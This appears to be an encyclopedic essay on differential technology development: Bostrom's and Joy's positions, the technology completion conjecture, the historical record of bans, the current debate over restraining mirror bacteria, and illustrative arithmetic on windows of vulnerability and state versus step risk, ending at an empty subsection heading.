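# Steering technological change: hastening protective technologies and shifting incentives instead of halting progress

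## What does it mean to steer technology instead of stopping it?

Differential technology development is a strategy for reducing the dangers of new technology by influencing which technologies arrive first. Its supporters try to speed up inventions that reduce risk and delay those that raise it, so that protection is ready when people need it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in 2002, when the main worries included engineered viruses and hypothetical self-replicating machines. Later writers have applied it to climate change, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. People usually contrast it with prohibition, which is meant to keep a dangerous technology from ever existing, and with proposals to slow technology as a whole.

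Cars are an example of a technology that could have been made safer sooner without being stopped. People drove for decades before seat belts became standard equipment, and carmakers took about as long to design crumple zones, the parts of a car's body that fold in a crash and absorb its force. If both had arrived with the first mass-produced cars, manufacturers would have sold much the same vehicles and drivers would have gone to the same places, but a good many people who died in crashes in the years between would have survived.

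The delay occurred partly because engineers learn what crashes do to people by studying crashes. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg cites car safety as a case where a technology spread slowly enough for people to watch its effects and build protection in response. A society can learn this way when each accident is small, but not when the first one might leave no chance to recover. This is why much of the writing on this subject concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

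### Whether, when and in what order

People arguing about dangerous technology often conflate three questions: whether anyone will ever build it, when, and what else will exist by then. Someone can be sure it will be built and still care a great deal about the other two questions.

Steering technology can shorten the window of vulnerability, which is the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the arrival of adequate protection against it. There is no window if the protection arrives first. If the capability arrives in 2040 and the protection in 2055, the window lasts fifteen years. Slowing all technology by a decade moves the dates to 2050 and 2065 but leaves the window just as long. Delaying only the capability by a decade, or hastening only the protection by a decade, shortens the window to five years.

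The general slowdown still has some value, since it postpones the harm and may give governments time to become more competent. The two ways of narrowing the window also have different drawbacks. Delay deprives people of whatever good the dangerous technology would have done in those years, while hastening costs research money and may not work. The arithmetic also assumes that D and P are independent, and often they aren't. Crumple zones were designed only after cars existed, so delaying the car would have delayed them too.

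Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that it also matters who builds a technology and in what context. *Differential technological development*, an online introduction to the subject, reproduces the passage. Bostrom is answering people who think it is futile to cut research funding because somebody else will do the work anyway. Even if they are right that the technology will eventually be developed (a view close to what Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture), funders can still change the circumstances in which that happens by increasing or cutting funding.

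### Relinquishment and its rival

One of the best-known calls to stop came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who wrote in Wired (2000) about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (construction at the scale of molecules) and robotics. Joy thought these technologies would be harder to contain than the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century because their products might copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could keep spreading. Companies were also pursuing them for profit, whereas government laboratories had developed most of the older weapons. The work relied on knowledge that anyone could copy and didn't need a scarce material like uranium.

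Joy considered protective technology and rejected it. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of artificial immune system for the biosphere, which would hunt down dangerous replicating machines. Joy objected that nothing could stop such a system from attacking the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He also argued that shields against dangerous robots or engineered organisms would not be ready in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as what they guarded against. He concluded that "the only realistic alternative" was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

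Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. In Joy's account, the United States had realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but very little to copy, so building them would mostly arm its enemies. Joy acknowledged that the new cases would be much harder, because military and commercial work were more difficult to tell apart than in 1945, and checking that companies had given something up would require inspection on an unprecedented scale. Joy expected people to resist the resulting loss of privacy and trade secrecy.

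In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom shared much of Joy's alarm and also expected a destructive nanomachine to be considerably easier to build than a defence against it. But he argued that in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance, nobody can fully enforce a ban on a technology that is profitable and needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals still prevents most of the harm, but if a machine can replicate in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. Bostrom thought people can influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what order, so he proposed trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

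Joy, who distrusted the shields, and Bostrom, who distrusted the bans, could both be right, in which case neither remedy is enough alone. Bostrom seems to have seen this, because the same paper discusses what to do if dangerous replicators become possible well before any defence. He proposes limiting the underlying technology until countermeasures are in place, with monitoring and, as a last resort, force against states that refuse to join. That is much more coercive than "steering technology" suggests. Joy's later language moved closer to steering, at least judging by the headline that Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, gave to one of Joy's talks: "We Can't Pick The Future But We Can Steer It".

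### From implementation to development

Bostrom (2019) restated the principle in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a paper on whether some future invention could make the destruction of civilisation likely by default. In the new version, the aim is to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and "accelerate the development of beneficial technologies", with special weight on those that raise or reduce existential risk, including risks from nature. Bostrom also extended the principle to technologies that could devastate civilisation without ending it.

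The change from "implementation" to "development" means intervening earlier. A regulator can hold back implementation, the stage at which people put a technology to use, by refusing to license a finished product. Holding back development means acting on research, before there is a product to license. The 2002 paper already discussed rates of development in the sentence before its definition, and the 2019 paper cites that paper as the source of the principle, so the new wording should not be read as a change of doctrine.

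Developing a protective technology does not end a period of vulnerability unless the technology is also put to use. American engineers developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and the locks began to reduce that risk in the 1960s. But Sandberg recounts that resentment in the military delayed their implementation for years after they became mandatory, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

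### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Bostrom's definitions divide technologies into dangerous and beneficial ones but don't explain much about how one technology makes another less dangerous. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) address this question in *Differential technology development*. They start from climate policy, where low-emission energy reduces the damage from fossil fuels, and ask whether governments could use the same approach against other risks. They propose looking for cases where one technology lowers the risk from another, then trying to change the relative timing of the two. They distinguish three ways one technology can lower the risk from another.

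A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself so that it does less harm. Examples include coded locks on nuclear weapons and equipment that captures carbon dioxide from fossil fuel power stations.

A defensive technology leaves the risky technology as it is and reduces the harm that results. A vaccine against a whole class of viruses would protect people from an engineered strain without changing genetic engineering itself. Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, also puts seat belts and crumple zones in this group, arguing that they leave the basic technology of the car alone. That seems debatable, since a crumple zone is part of the car and one could just as well call it a safety technology.

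A substitute technology provides the same benefit as a risky one, but with less risk. Solar power can replace coal, and manufacturers found replacements for the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

The boundaries between the three kinds are blurry, but the classification is useful because each kind needs cooperation from different people. A lock protects a weapon only if the owner installs it and uses it properly, so safety technologies do little about a developer who doesn't care about safety. Vaccination works without an attacker's consent, but someone has to make and deliver the vaccine. A substitute depends on buyers, who will mostly care about its price and whether it works.

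### The history of the term

The practice is much older than the name. Sandberg cites the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period, as possibly the first example. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states, and they also developed and taught defensive warfare, hoping to make aggression impractical.

Bostrom's own phrase was "differential technological development". Several later accounts, including Sandberg's, credit it to *Superintelligence*, but it appeared twelve years earlier in his 2002 paper. When Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues announced their preprint, they said they had also considered "responsible innovation sequencing" and "differential progress". They stayed close to Bostrom's wording because they thought it would fit best into the academic literature on responsible innovation, which had mostly dealt with shaping individual technologies.

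The wording still changed between versions. An early version, *Differential technology development* (2022), called the idea "a responsible innovation principle" in its subtitle. The revised preprint called it "an innovation governance consideration", and its abstract described the idea as one lens for generating options, not a substitute for broader governance. The version published in the journal *Science and Public Policy*, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), dropped the old name from the title. Its abstract uses the new name without explaining the change. The earlier revisions suggest a wish to claim less, but this is a guess. The later versions are bolder in one respect. The early abstract suggested that the idea may help to "delay" risk-increasing technologies, while the revised and published abstracts say "delay or halt".

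Two related terms are common. EA Forum's *Differential progress* defines "differential progress" as hastening or delaying progress of any kind, including better treaties and institutions as well as better machines. "d/acc" stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, a programme that *Beyond Defensive Technology* credits to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

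### Where slowing down fits

The EA Forum entry says that Bostrom offered his proposal as an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole. He still wants to slow some technologies, and half of the original definition is about delay. In the 2019 paper, he dismisses a general halt to invention as unrealistic and argues that, if it were possible, it would itself be a catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation. But he also tells researchers not to work on bioweapons, or on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, which could make weapons material easier to produce.

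Joy never asked for an end to all research, and he and Bostrom would discourage much of the same work. They disagree mostly about the purpose of restraint. Joy wanted humanity to forgo certain knowledge, whereas Bostrom mostly wants more time to develop protections.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks that even Bostrom is too dismissive of bans. Nielsen points out that house locks won't stop a determined burglar, but people are still better off having them. On this view, an imperfect ban can still help change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg accepts that slowing risky technologies can be important but thinks speeding up protective ones deserves more study, given how often controls have been evaded. The two differ in emphasis, and a strategy can include both approaches.

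Someone who wants to change the order in which technologies arrive has roughly four options. One is to develop protective technologies sooner, as cryptographers are doing by designing encryption to withstand quantum computers before anyone has built one large enough to break today's encryption. Funders and scientists can also move money and talent from hazardous research to safer work. Governments can change incentives so that a company or state no longer profits from a use that harms everyone else. The last option is to delay the dangerous technology itself. All four require some ability to predict what a technology will do and some power to affect when it arrives, and Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that people sometimes have both.

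## Can a technology that is possible be kept from ever being built?

People who prefer steering to prohibition often believe that prohibition can't last. The usual statement of this belief is the technology completion conjecture, which is a narrower claim than it first appears. Bostrom (2009) proposed in *The Future of Humanity* that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom used the same wording five years later in *Superintelligence*.

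### What the conjecture claims

The conjecture applies only while research continues. A war, a pandemic or, in principle, a worldwide decision to give up science could end research. Someone who expects civilisation to collapse in 2100 can accept the conjecture and still think that nobody will ever build most possible technologies.

The conjecture is also about capabilities, meaning what technology lets people do, not about particular machines. Airships and aeroplanes can both carry people across an ocean, so the conjecture would hold even if nobody had ever built an airship. Its scope depends on how broadly one reads "important" and "basic". In EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, which omits both words, humanity obtains every technological capability that the laws of physics allow.

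Sandberg describes a problem with that looser version. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while civilisation has limited matter and time, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. Sandberg finds this objection uninteresting. On this reading, the important question is whether an advanced civilisation could achieve any significant capability if it, or some small group within it, wanted to. That isn't quite Bostrom's claim, since a society can be able to build something and never do so.

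Finally, the conjecture has no time limit. Bostrom accepts that funding can bring one capability forward at the expense of another, and claims only that the neglected one will also arrive eventually. Arrival in 3040 would fit this claim as well as arrival in 2040, so a government can't use the conjecture to predict how long a ban will last. No past ban can refute the conjecture either, because its supporters can always reply that not enough time has passed.

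Bostrom describes two ways the claim could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people would never reach it, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop some important technology but never do so, even though research continued. Anyone who hopes to prevent a technology permanently is relying on the second possibility.

### Why it might be true

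Bostrom's main argument is that technologies become easier to develop over time. Suppose a government refuses to fund a dangerous line of research. Scientists in other fields go on improving their instruments and their understanding of nature, until somebody finds an indirect route to the same capability or the direct route takes very little effort. By then, a ban may have to restrain any competent graduate student, rather than just a few national laboratories.

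Sandberg gives the example of genetic engineering. In 1923, when nobody could do it, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote about using it to improve human health. Since then, the entrepreneur Elizabeth Parrish has undergone an experimental gene therapy, and the Chinese scientist He Jiankui has altered human embryos, both without state oversight.

This is a mild form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course that society can do little to change. Bostrom expects different courses to lead to the same capabilities in the long run, but he doesn't think the whole course is fixed. If history were run again, the Industrial Revolution might come at another time and place, or there might be a slow trickle of inventions instead.

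Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so. *Differential technological development* reproduces a note from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about a technology that gives its inventors and their country a small benefit but does a larger harm to everyone. A fairly altruistic scientist might reason that somebody will build it and cause the harm anyway, so they might as well take the benefit. If scientists in every country think like this, they may build something that none of them wanted. Bostrom also notices that researchers who call funding cuts futile almost never say the same about funding increases.

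### Inventions that came twice and inventions that came late

The historical evidence that inventions are inevitable comes mostly from cases where people invented the same thing independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, including calculus, photography, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. They thought that once a culture has the necessary ingredients, somebody will combine them. People would still have had telephones without Alexander Graham Bell, since Elisha Gray was working on one too.

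The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that scientific discoveries are normally made by more than one person independently. He thought many discoveries with a single discoverer look like exceptions only because rivals dropped their work when someone else published first. With Elinor Barber, he had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and the rest had more.

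Later researchers asked whether chance could produce the same pattern. In *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979), the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton assumed that many people try independently to make each discovery. If each discovery is made μ times on average in some period, the share made exactly k times follows the Poisson distribution, e^(−μ)μ^k/k!. Simonton found that the historical lists fit this distribution well when μ is a little below one.

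Merton's figures give a similar result. He counted 179 double discoveries and 51 triples. In a Poisson distribution the ratio of triples to doubles is μ/3, so μ is about 0.85. About 43% of the available discoveries would then go unmade in the period, 36% would have one discoverer and 21% would have several. If people kept searching at the same rate for five such periods, only about 1.4% would remain unmade. The evidence on multiples is therefore compatible with a lot of contingency in any one generation and very little in the long run, which is roughly what Bostrom claims.

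The calculation assumes that all discoveries are equally easy and that people keep looking for them, but a ban is meant to make them stop. The lists also contain only things that somebody invented, so they can't show how many possible inventions nobody has made. Some of the matches are loose, too. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that Ogburn and Thomas had grouped quite different inventions under the same name.

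People could also have made some inventions much earlier than they did. Sandberg calls these "sleeping beauties" and mentions semaphore, which sends messages by visible signals from one tower to the next. Robert Hooke described such a system to the Royal Society in 1684, but France didn't open its first long line until 1794. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculating engine in the 1820s, and engineers completed most of one in 1991, although the workshops of Babbage's time could probably have made the parts accurately enough. Even without any ban, lack of money or interest was enough to delay both inventions for more than a century, which is a long time for anyone trying to prepare for a dangerous technology.

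### It only takes one

Indifference can't be relied on when many people are able to build the technology. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg consider a group of well-meaning actors, any one of whom can take some action that affects everybody. Each has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm, and some will get it wrong. Whoever overestimates the benefits the most will tend to be the one who goes ahead.

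Suppose that building a certain technology would be harmful, and that each of n independent actors has a probability p of misjudging it and building it. The chance that all of them refrain is (1−p)^n, so the chance that at least one builds it is 1−(1−p)^n. With 100 actors and p at 1%, that chance is about 63%.

With ten actors, the chance would be under 10%. Keeping 100 actors but cutting p from 1% to 0.1% has about the same effect. However, if the technology then becomes cheap enough for 1,000 actors, the chance goes back up to 63%. More time raises the chance in the same way as more actors. If p is 1% per decade, then over a century 100 actors have 1,000 opportunities to make the mistake, and one of them will almost certainly do so.

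Real actors are not independent. They read the same journals and listen to the same experts, so they will often be right or wrong together, which makes a lone mistake less likely than the formula implies. They can also agree to defer to the group's judgement, as the three philosophers recommend, but this doesn't always work. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about experiments relevant to a nuclear chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results that spring anyway, and others then saw little point in holding theirs back. The model also leaves out people who don't mean well.

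### The record of bans

Sandberg surveys attempts to restrain technology and finds many failures. Canada banned margarine between 1886 and 1949, largely because the dairy industry wanted the ban. In the 1990s the United States used export controls to try to limit the spread of strong encryption, but people could easily copy algorithms and code across borders. Governments have tried for decades to suppress recreational drugs, but production and use remain widespread.

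The drug bans did greatly reduce scientific research into the drugs, but criminals found new ways to make fentanyl and designed new substances that the law didn't cover. Sandberg concludes that bans affect research and commerce more than they affect technologies, since scientists need grants and a good reputation, and companies fear lawsuits. The people a ban stops most easily may therefore be the ones who would have worked on protective technologies.

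The partial successes include two treaties that governments agreed to before the weapons were ready. A 1977 convention bans military weather modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. The American military had tried seeding clouds during the Vietnam War, with unreliable results, and nobody has made weather a useful weapon since. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons meant to blind people. Few states seem to want them, though some have developed lasers that dazzle people or disable sensors, which may partly get around the rule. After the birth of Dolly the sheep, most countries condemned or banned human reproductive cloning, and Sandberg thinks this worked simply because hardly anyone wanted to clone people.

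Nuclear weapons are different, because several states have wanted them very much. Governments couldn't keep the basic science secret, but they could restrict materials and key components, since building a bomb takes difficult engineering. Even so, Sandberg thinks non-proliferation has depended more on political pressure than on law. It has limited who has the weapons, but it came too late to prevent them from existing.

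None of these bans was fully effective, but Sandberg infers from them that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities or has an obvious use, when few people want it, or when one body can decide on a ban and enforce it. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved.

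It's hard to know how much the successful bans accomplished. An unreliable weapon that nobody wanted might have gone unbuilt even without a treaty. The survey contains no clear case in which a ban permanently prevented something that was cheap, easy to hide and in strong demand. But a technology that people gave up early leaves few traces, so historians may be undercounting the successes.

Biological weapons, Bill Joy's precedent for relinquishment, also show how badly a ban can fail when nobody checks compliance. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work ran through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated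 meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspectors, and a weapons plant can look very much like a vaccine plant.

The convention still lacks formal verification. But CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that biological weapons haven't become widespread as many people feared, and gives the treaty a major part of the credit. The treaty failed to stop a determined superpower, but it may have discouraged many states with less interest in the weapons.

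AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for technologies that people declined to pursue although they seemed to have good reasons to want them. The group took up the subject partly because people often dismiss proposals to pause AI as impossible. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by the group's founder Katja Grace, lists examples including geoengineering, human cloning, some kinds of genetic modification and much of nuclear energy. It also lists vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year.

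These cases suggest that useful technologies aren't always built promptly. They don't show that any technology stays unbuilt forever, and the strep A ban did end. They also suggest that societies aren't especially good at choosing what to hold back, since a strep A vaccine would have been a protective technology.

### Mirror life

Scientists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria well before anyone can build them. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and DocCheck's *In Deckung, Spiegelkeim!* (2026) still described mirror bacteria as hypothetical in mid-November 2026.

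The danger is that other organisms might not recognise mirror bacteria. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that immune systems, and the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check, evolved to deal with molecules of the natural form. If so, mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. Most existing antibiotics would also fail, because they are shaped to fit targets of the natural form.

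Two features make mirror life suited to prevention. First, it can't evolve from existing life, because small steps can't reverse all of an organism's molecules at once, so it won't exist on Earth unless somebody makes it. Second, defence looks unusually hopeless. WHO thinks scientists could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for people, though making and distributing them in time would be very hard. Protecting every other species at risk would likely be impossible. Hastening defensive technology, as people who favour steering usually advise, would therefore leave most of the living world exposed.

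In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries published a warning in the journal *Science*, along with a long technical report. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with engineered safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that these organisms would not pose "extraordinary dangers". According to the J. Craig Venter Institute, creating mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for several of the scientists.

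They wanted other work in the field to continue. Mirror versions of single molecules can't reproduce, and they could make good drugs because they break down slowly in the body and tend not to provoke the immune system. Slides on the US National Academies website list the proposals, which were meant as a starting point. Work on mirror molecules for medicine and on ordinary synthetic cells should continue, as should research into the risks that doesn't bring mirror bacteria closer, and governments should consider controls on precursor technologies.

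#### What has happened since the warning

Funders were among the first to act. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several US funders have confirmed they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or have told the synthetic biologists they support to avoid enabling it. The British funding agency UKRI took the milder step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. A UNESCO committee called for a moratorium.

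Governments have mostly gathered advice. The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025) summarises a meeting where experts wanted a clear distinction between mirror components and anything able to replicate itself, because banning all research called "mirror life" could end useful work on medicines and materials. It is explicitly not a statement of policy. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, said that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

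The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, then regulating the key enabling technologies after more discussion. It has since convened an international working group to recommend where to set limits. The group had not published its report as of June 2026.

Some people would like to use the Biological Weapons Convention to keep mirror bacteria from being made. The convention has 190 states parties, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and diplomats could attend a side event on mirror biology during its talks in Geneva in August 2026. But the convention prohibits weapons, and a scientist who made a mirror bacterium out of curiosity would not be making a weapon. The talks were also going slowly. Every state has to agree, and CBW Events describes delegates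 who refused in the plenary to confirm text they had already accepted informally. The next review conference is due in 2027.

So the restraint that exists is mostly voluntary, which may be enough for now. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, published in July 2026, found no group known to be working on a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

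#### Where to draw the line

Most of the current argument is about an intermediate step, the mirror ribosome. Every cell needs ribosomes, which assemble proteins by following genetic instructions. A ribosome consists of more than 50 proteins and several intricately folded strands of RNA, and nobody can yet make a synthetic one, mirror or ordinary, that works well enough to run a cell. A mirror ribosome would be a cheap way to produce mirror proteins for drugs, but it would also supply one of the hardest parts of a mirror bacterium to make. WHO notes that some scientists consider the mirror ribosome a red line.

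Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the line should be some distance from the final bad outcome, because otherwise crossing it even slightly puts the world at risk. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes but could accept them if nobody ever put one into a cell. Another proposal would let DNA manufacturers sell a customer a few mirror genes but nothing close to a whole genome. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel in Geneva where the science adviser Gérard Escher also preferred clear, narrow red lines to a sweeping framework meant to anticipate every danger.

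David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that the danger is so great. He told BBC Science Focus that short mirror peptides have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects drug-resistant natural germs to be a much bigger threat. GESDA notes that much of the recent effort to publicise the risk has come from philanthropies and networks concerned with existential risk, whereas mainstream public agencies paid for the early science. The source of the publicity is a reason to check the claims carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Some funders are now paying for experiments on the points Perrin raises.

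#### Will the restraint hold?

By Sandberg's conditions, the prospects of keeping mirror bacteria from being built are currently fairly good. Few people want them. WHO sees little benefit in them beyond satisfying curiosity and producing mirror molecules, and it thinks better chemical synthesis could supply enough of those molecules anyway. Building a mirror bacterium would also take large investments and major technical advances. No laboratory can do it today, so n, the number of capable actors in the unilateralist's curse, is zero, and scientists are trying to settle the rules before it rises.

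The number of people who could create mirror life will probably rise. BBC Science Focus quotes a UN board's warning that progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create and so increase "the range of actors who might attempt" it. Creating mirror life is usually estimated to take one to three decades, but AI could shorten that. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect AI to bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They think fields that depend on slow experiments will speed up less, and this may apply to mirror life, since building a cell takes many experiments.

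Enforcing a ban would also require a way to detect violations. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. That would help, but by the time anyone detected a mirror organism outdoors, it might be too late to contain it.

### What an imperfect ban can do

Nielsen disputes Bostrom's premise that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, arguing that commercial potential can change. Public opposition didn't stop nuclear power as a whole, but it plausibly stopped or greatly delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, without legislatures having to ban them.

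Nielsen anticipates the objection that those technologies then lacked commercial potential and so aren't counterexamples, but thinks it concedes the main point. If opponents can destroy a technology's commercial potential, then having that potential today doesn't show that the technology is unstoppable. The same reasoning applies to Sandberg's finding that bans work when few people want the technology, because demand can also change. Mirror bacteria already had little commercial appeal, but some scientists wanted to make them, and several of those changed their minds after studying the risks.

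Governments can also control a technology by restricting the supply of equipment needed to make it. Nielsen mentions ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. Since 2018, the United States has pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen guesses that a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up. Such controls are temporary, but a decade may be long enough to develop a vaccine or negotiate a treaty.

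### How much of the conjecture survives

The conjecture is plausible over the very long run. Costs fall, few inventions have depended on a single person, and the number of people able to break a ban tends to grow. But it is plausible partly because it is a weak claim. People who say that a technology is coming anyway usually mean that it will come soon, which the conjecture does not support. The semaphore, for example, was built a century after it became possible, even though no one opposed it.

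The conjecture is most useful as a warning about technologies that are cheap, easy to hide and in strong demand. History gives little reason to expect a ban on these to hold for good, and even a short delay may be hard to achieve. The conjecture is much weaker for technologies that few people want, that take rare equipment to build, or that have a safer substitute with the same benefit. Mirror bacteria currently meet all three conditions. If chemists learn to make mirror proteins cheaply, people will have the useful capability by another route, and the conjecture could be true even if nobody ever builds the bacteria. The remaining worry is that someone may want the bacteria for the damage they would do, because chemistry is no substitute for that purpose.

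## Why does it matter which technology arrives first?

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives two years before the defence against it, and each year without the defence brings a 2% chance of catastrophe. These numbers are illustrative. The chance of getting through both years is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, so this window of vulnerability carries a risk of about 4%. The table shows how that risk changes when people move one or both of the dates.

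| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Window | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 years | About 4% |
| Hasten the defence by one year | Year 10 | Year 11 | 1 year | 2% |
| Hasten the defence by two years | Year 10 | Year 10 | None | None |
| Delay the danger by two years | Year 12 | Year 12 | None | None |
| Delay both by two years | Year 12 | Year 14 | 2 years | About 4% |

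The table assumes that the defence works perfectly as soon as it arrives. If it only halved the danger, a 1% risk would remain every year, or about 40% over the next fifty years. In that case most of the risk would come after the defence arrived, and improving the defence would matter more than hastening it.

It also isn't obvious when the window opens. Writing about nanotechnology in 2002, Bostrom wanted defences in place before "many independent powers" could attack, because a technology that many people share is extremely hard to contain. On this view, the window may open only once a weapon spreads, rather than when the first laboratory builds it. Limiting the weapon to a few careful groups for two years could then do as much good as delaying its invention by the same amount of time.

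### When the dates are uncertain

Nobody knows these dates in advance. Suppose forecasters expect the danger in 10 years and the defence in 12, with each date independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 years. The gap between the dates then has a mean of 2 years and a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 years, so the defence has about a 32% chance of arriving first. Hastening it by one year raises that chance to about 41%, and by two years to 50%.

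So hastening the defence by two years, which removed all the risk in the table, now gives it only an even chance of arriving first. With the same 2% yearly chance of catastrophe, the average risk is about 5.5% if nobody hastens the defence, 4.3% if it is hastened by one year and 3.2% if it is hastened by two. The average starts above 4% because the defence might be ten years late, and arriving early can't offset that by reducing the risk below zero. People would have to hasten the defence by more than seven years to be 90% sure that it comes first, so even a defence that looks comfortably early is still worth hastening.

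The two arrival dates may be correlated, since both technologies often draw on the same science. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation of the gap falls to 3 years. The defence then comes first only 25% of the time, but hastening it by one year raises this to 37%, a gain of 12 percentage points, compared with 9 if the dates are independent. Hastening a technology slightly is therefore more likely to change the order when the two tend to arrive close together.

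### State risk and step risk

In these examples, the danger builds up year by year. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes such state risks, which grow for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, from step risks, which come from making a transition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. Unless people learn to deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Creating the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field, is a step risk. People run a step risk once, and they may be able to reduce it by preparing.

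Suppose a new technology would end a state risk of r per year, but introducing it after t years has a step risk of s(t). The chance of surviving both risks is (1−r)^t × (1−s(t)). Waiting another year improves that chance if the extra preparation lowers s by more than about r × (1−s).

As a rough rule, a technology that removes a state risk and is safe to introduce, such as a way of deflecting asteroids, should come as soon as possible. One with a large step risk should wait as long as preparation is reducing that risk faster than other risks accumulate. A technology that would make another safer to introduce should come first. Superintelligence is a hard case because it might be very dangerous to introduce but might also protect people from almost all other risks.

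### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

In 2002, Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that can build a wide range of objects atom by atom, possibly including copies of themselves. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point. If superintelligence came first, it could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology research, which would shorten the time between the first dangerous self-copying machines and adequate defences against them. Developing nanotechnology first would not bring a similar benefit, because it would do little to make superintelligence safer.

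Bostrom made one exception, for people who think it important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds (copying them into computers) rather than through AI. They might want nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier.

Nielsen objects to the claim that superintelligence would shorten the window, because it makes the situation worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose that, at today's pace, a dangerous replicator needs 10 more years of research and the defence needs 12. If superintelligence makes both ten times faster, the window shrinks from two years to about ten weeks. But if the attackers' work goes ten times faster and the defenders' only twice as fast, perhaps because defenders have to build and distribute equipment all over the world, the replicator arrives after one year and the defence after six, so the window grows to five years.

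Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technology development. In 2002 more people were publicly worried about nanotechnology, and Nielsen wonders whether people's views of what is protective depend on which danger they hear most about. Even so, he finds it at least plausible that using superintelligence for protection will prove essential. Sandberg describes the argument for developing superintelligence first as widely debated, and adds that even a superintelligence may be unable to handle some risks, and that its existence may create others.

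#### Putting numbers on the order

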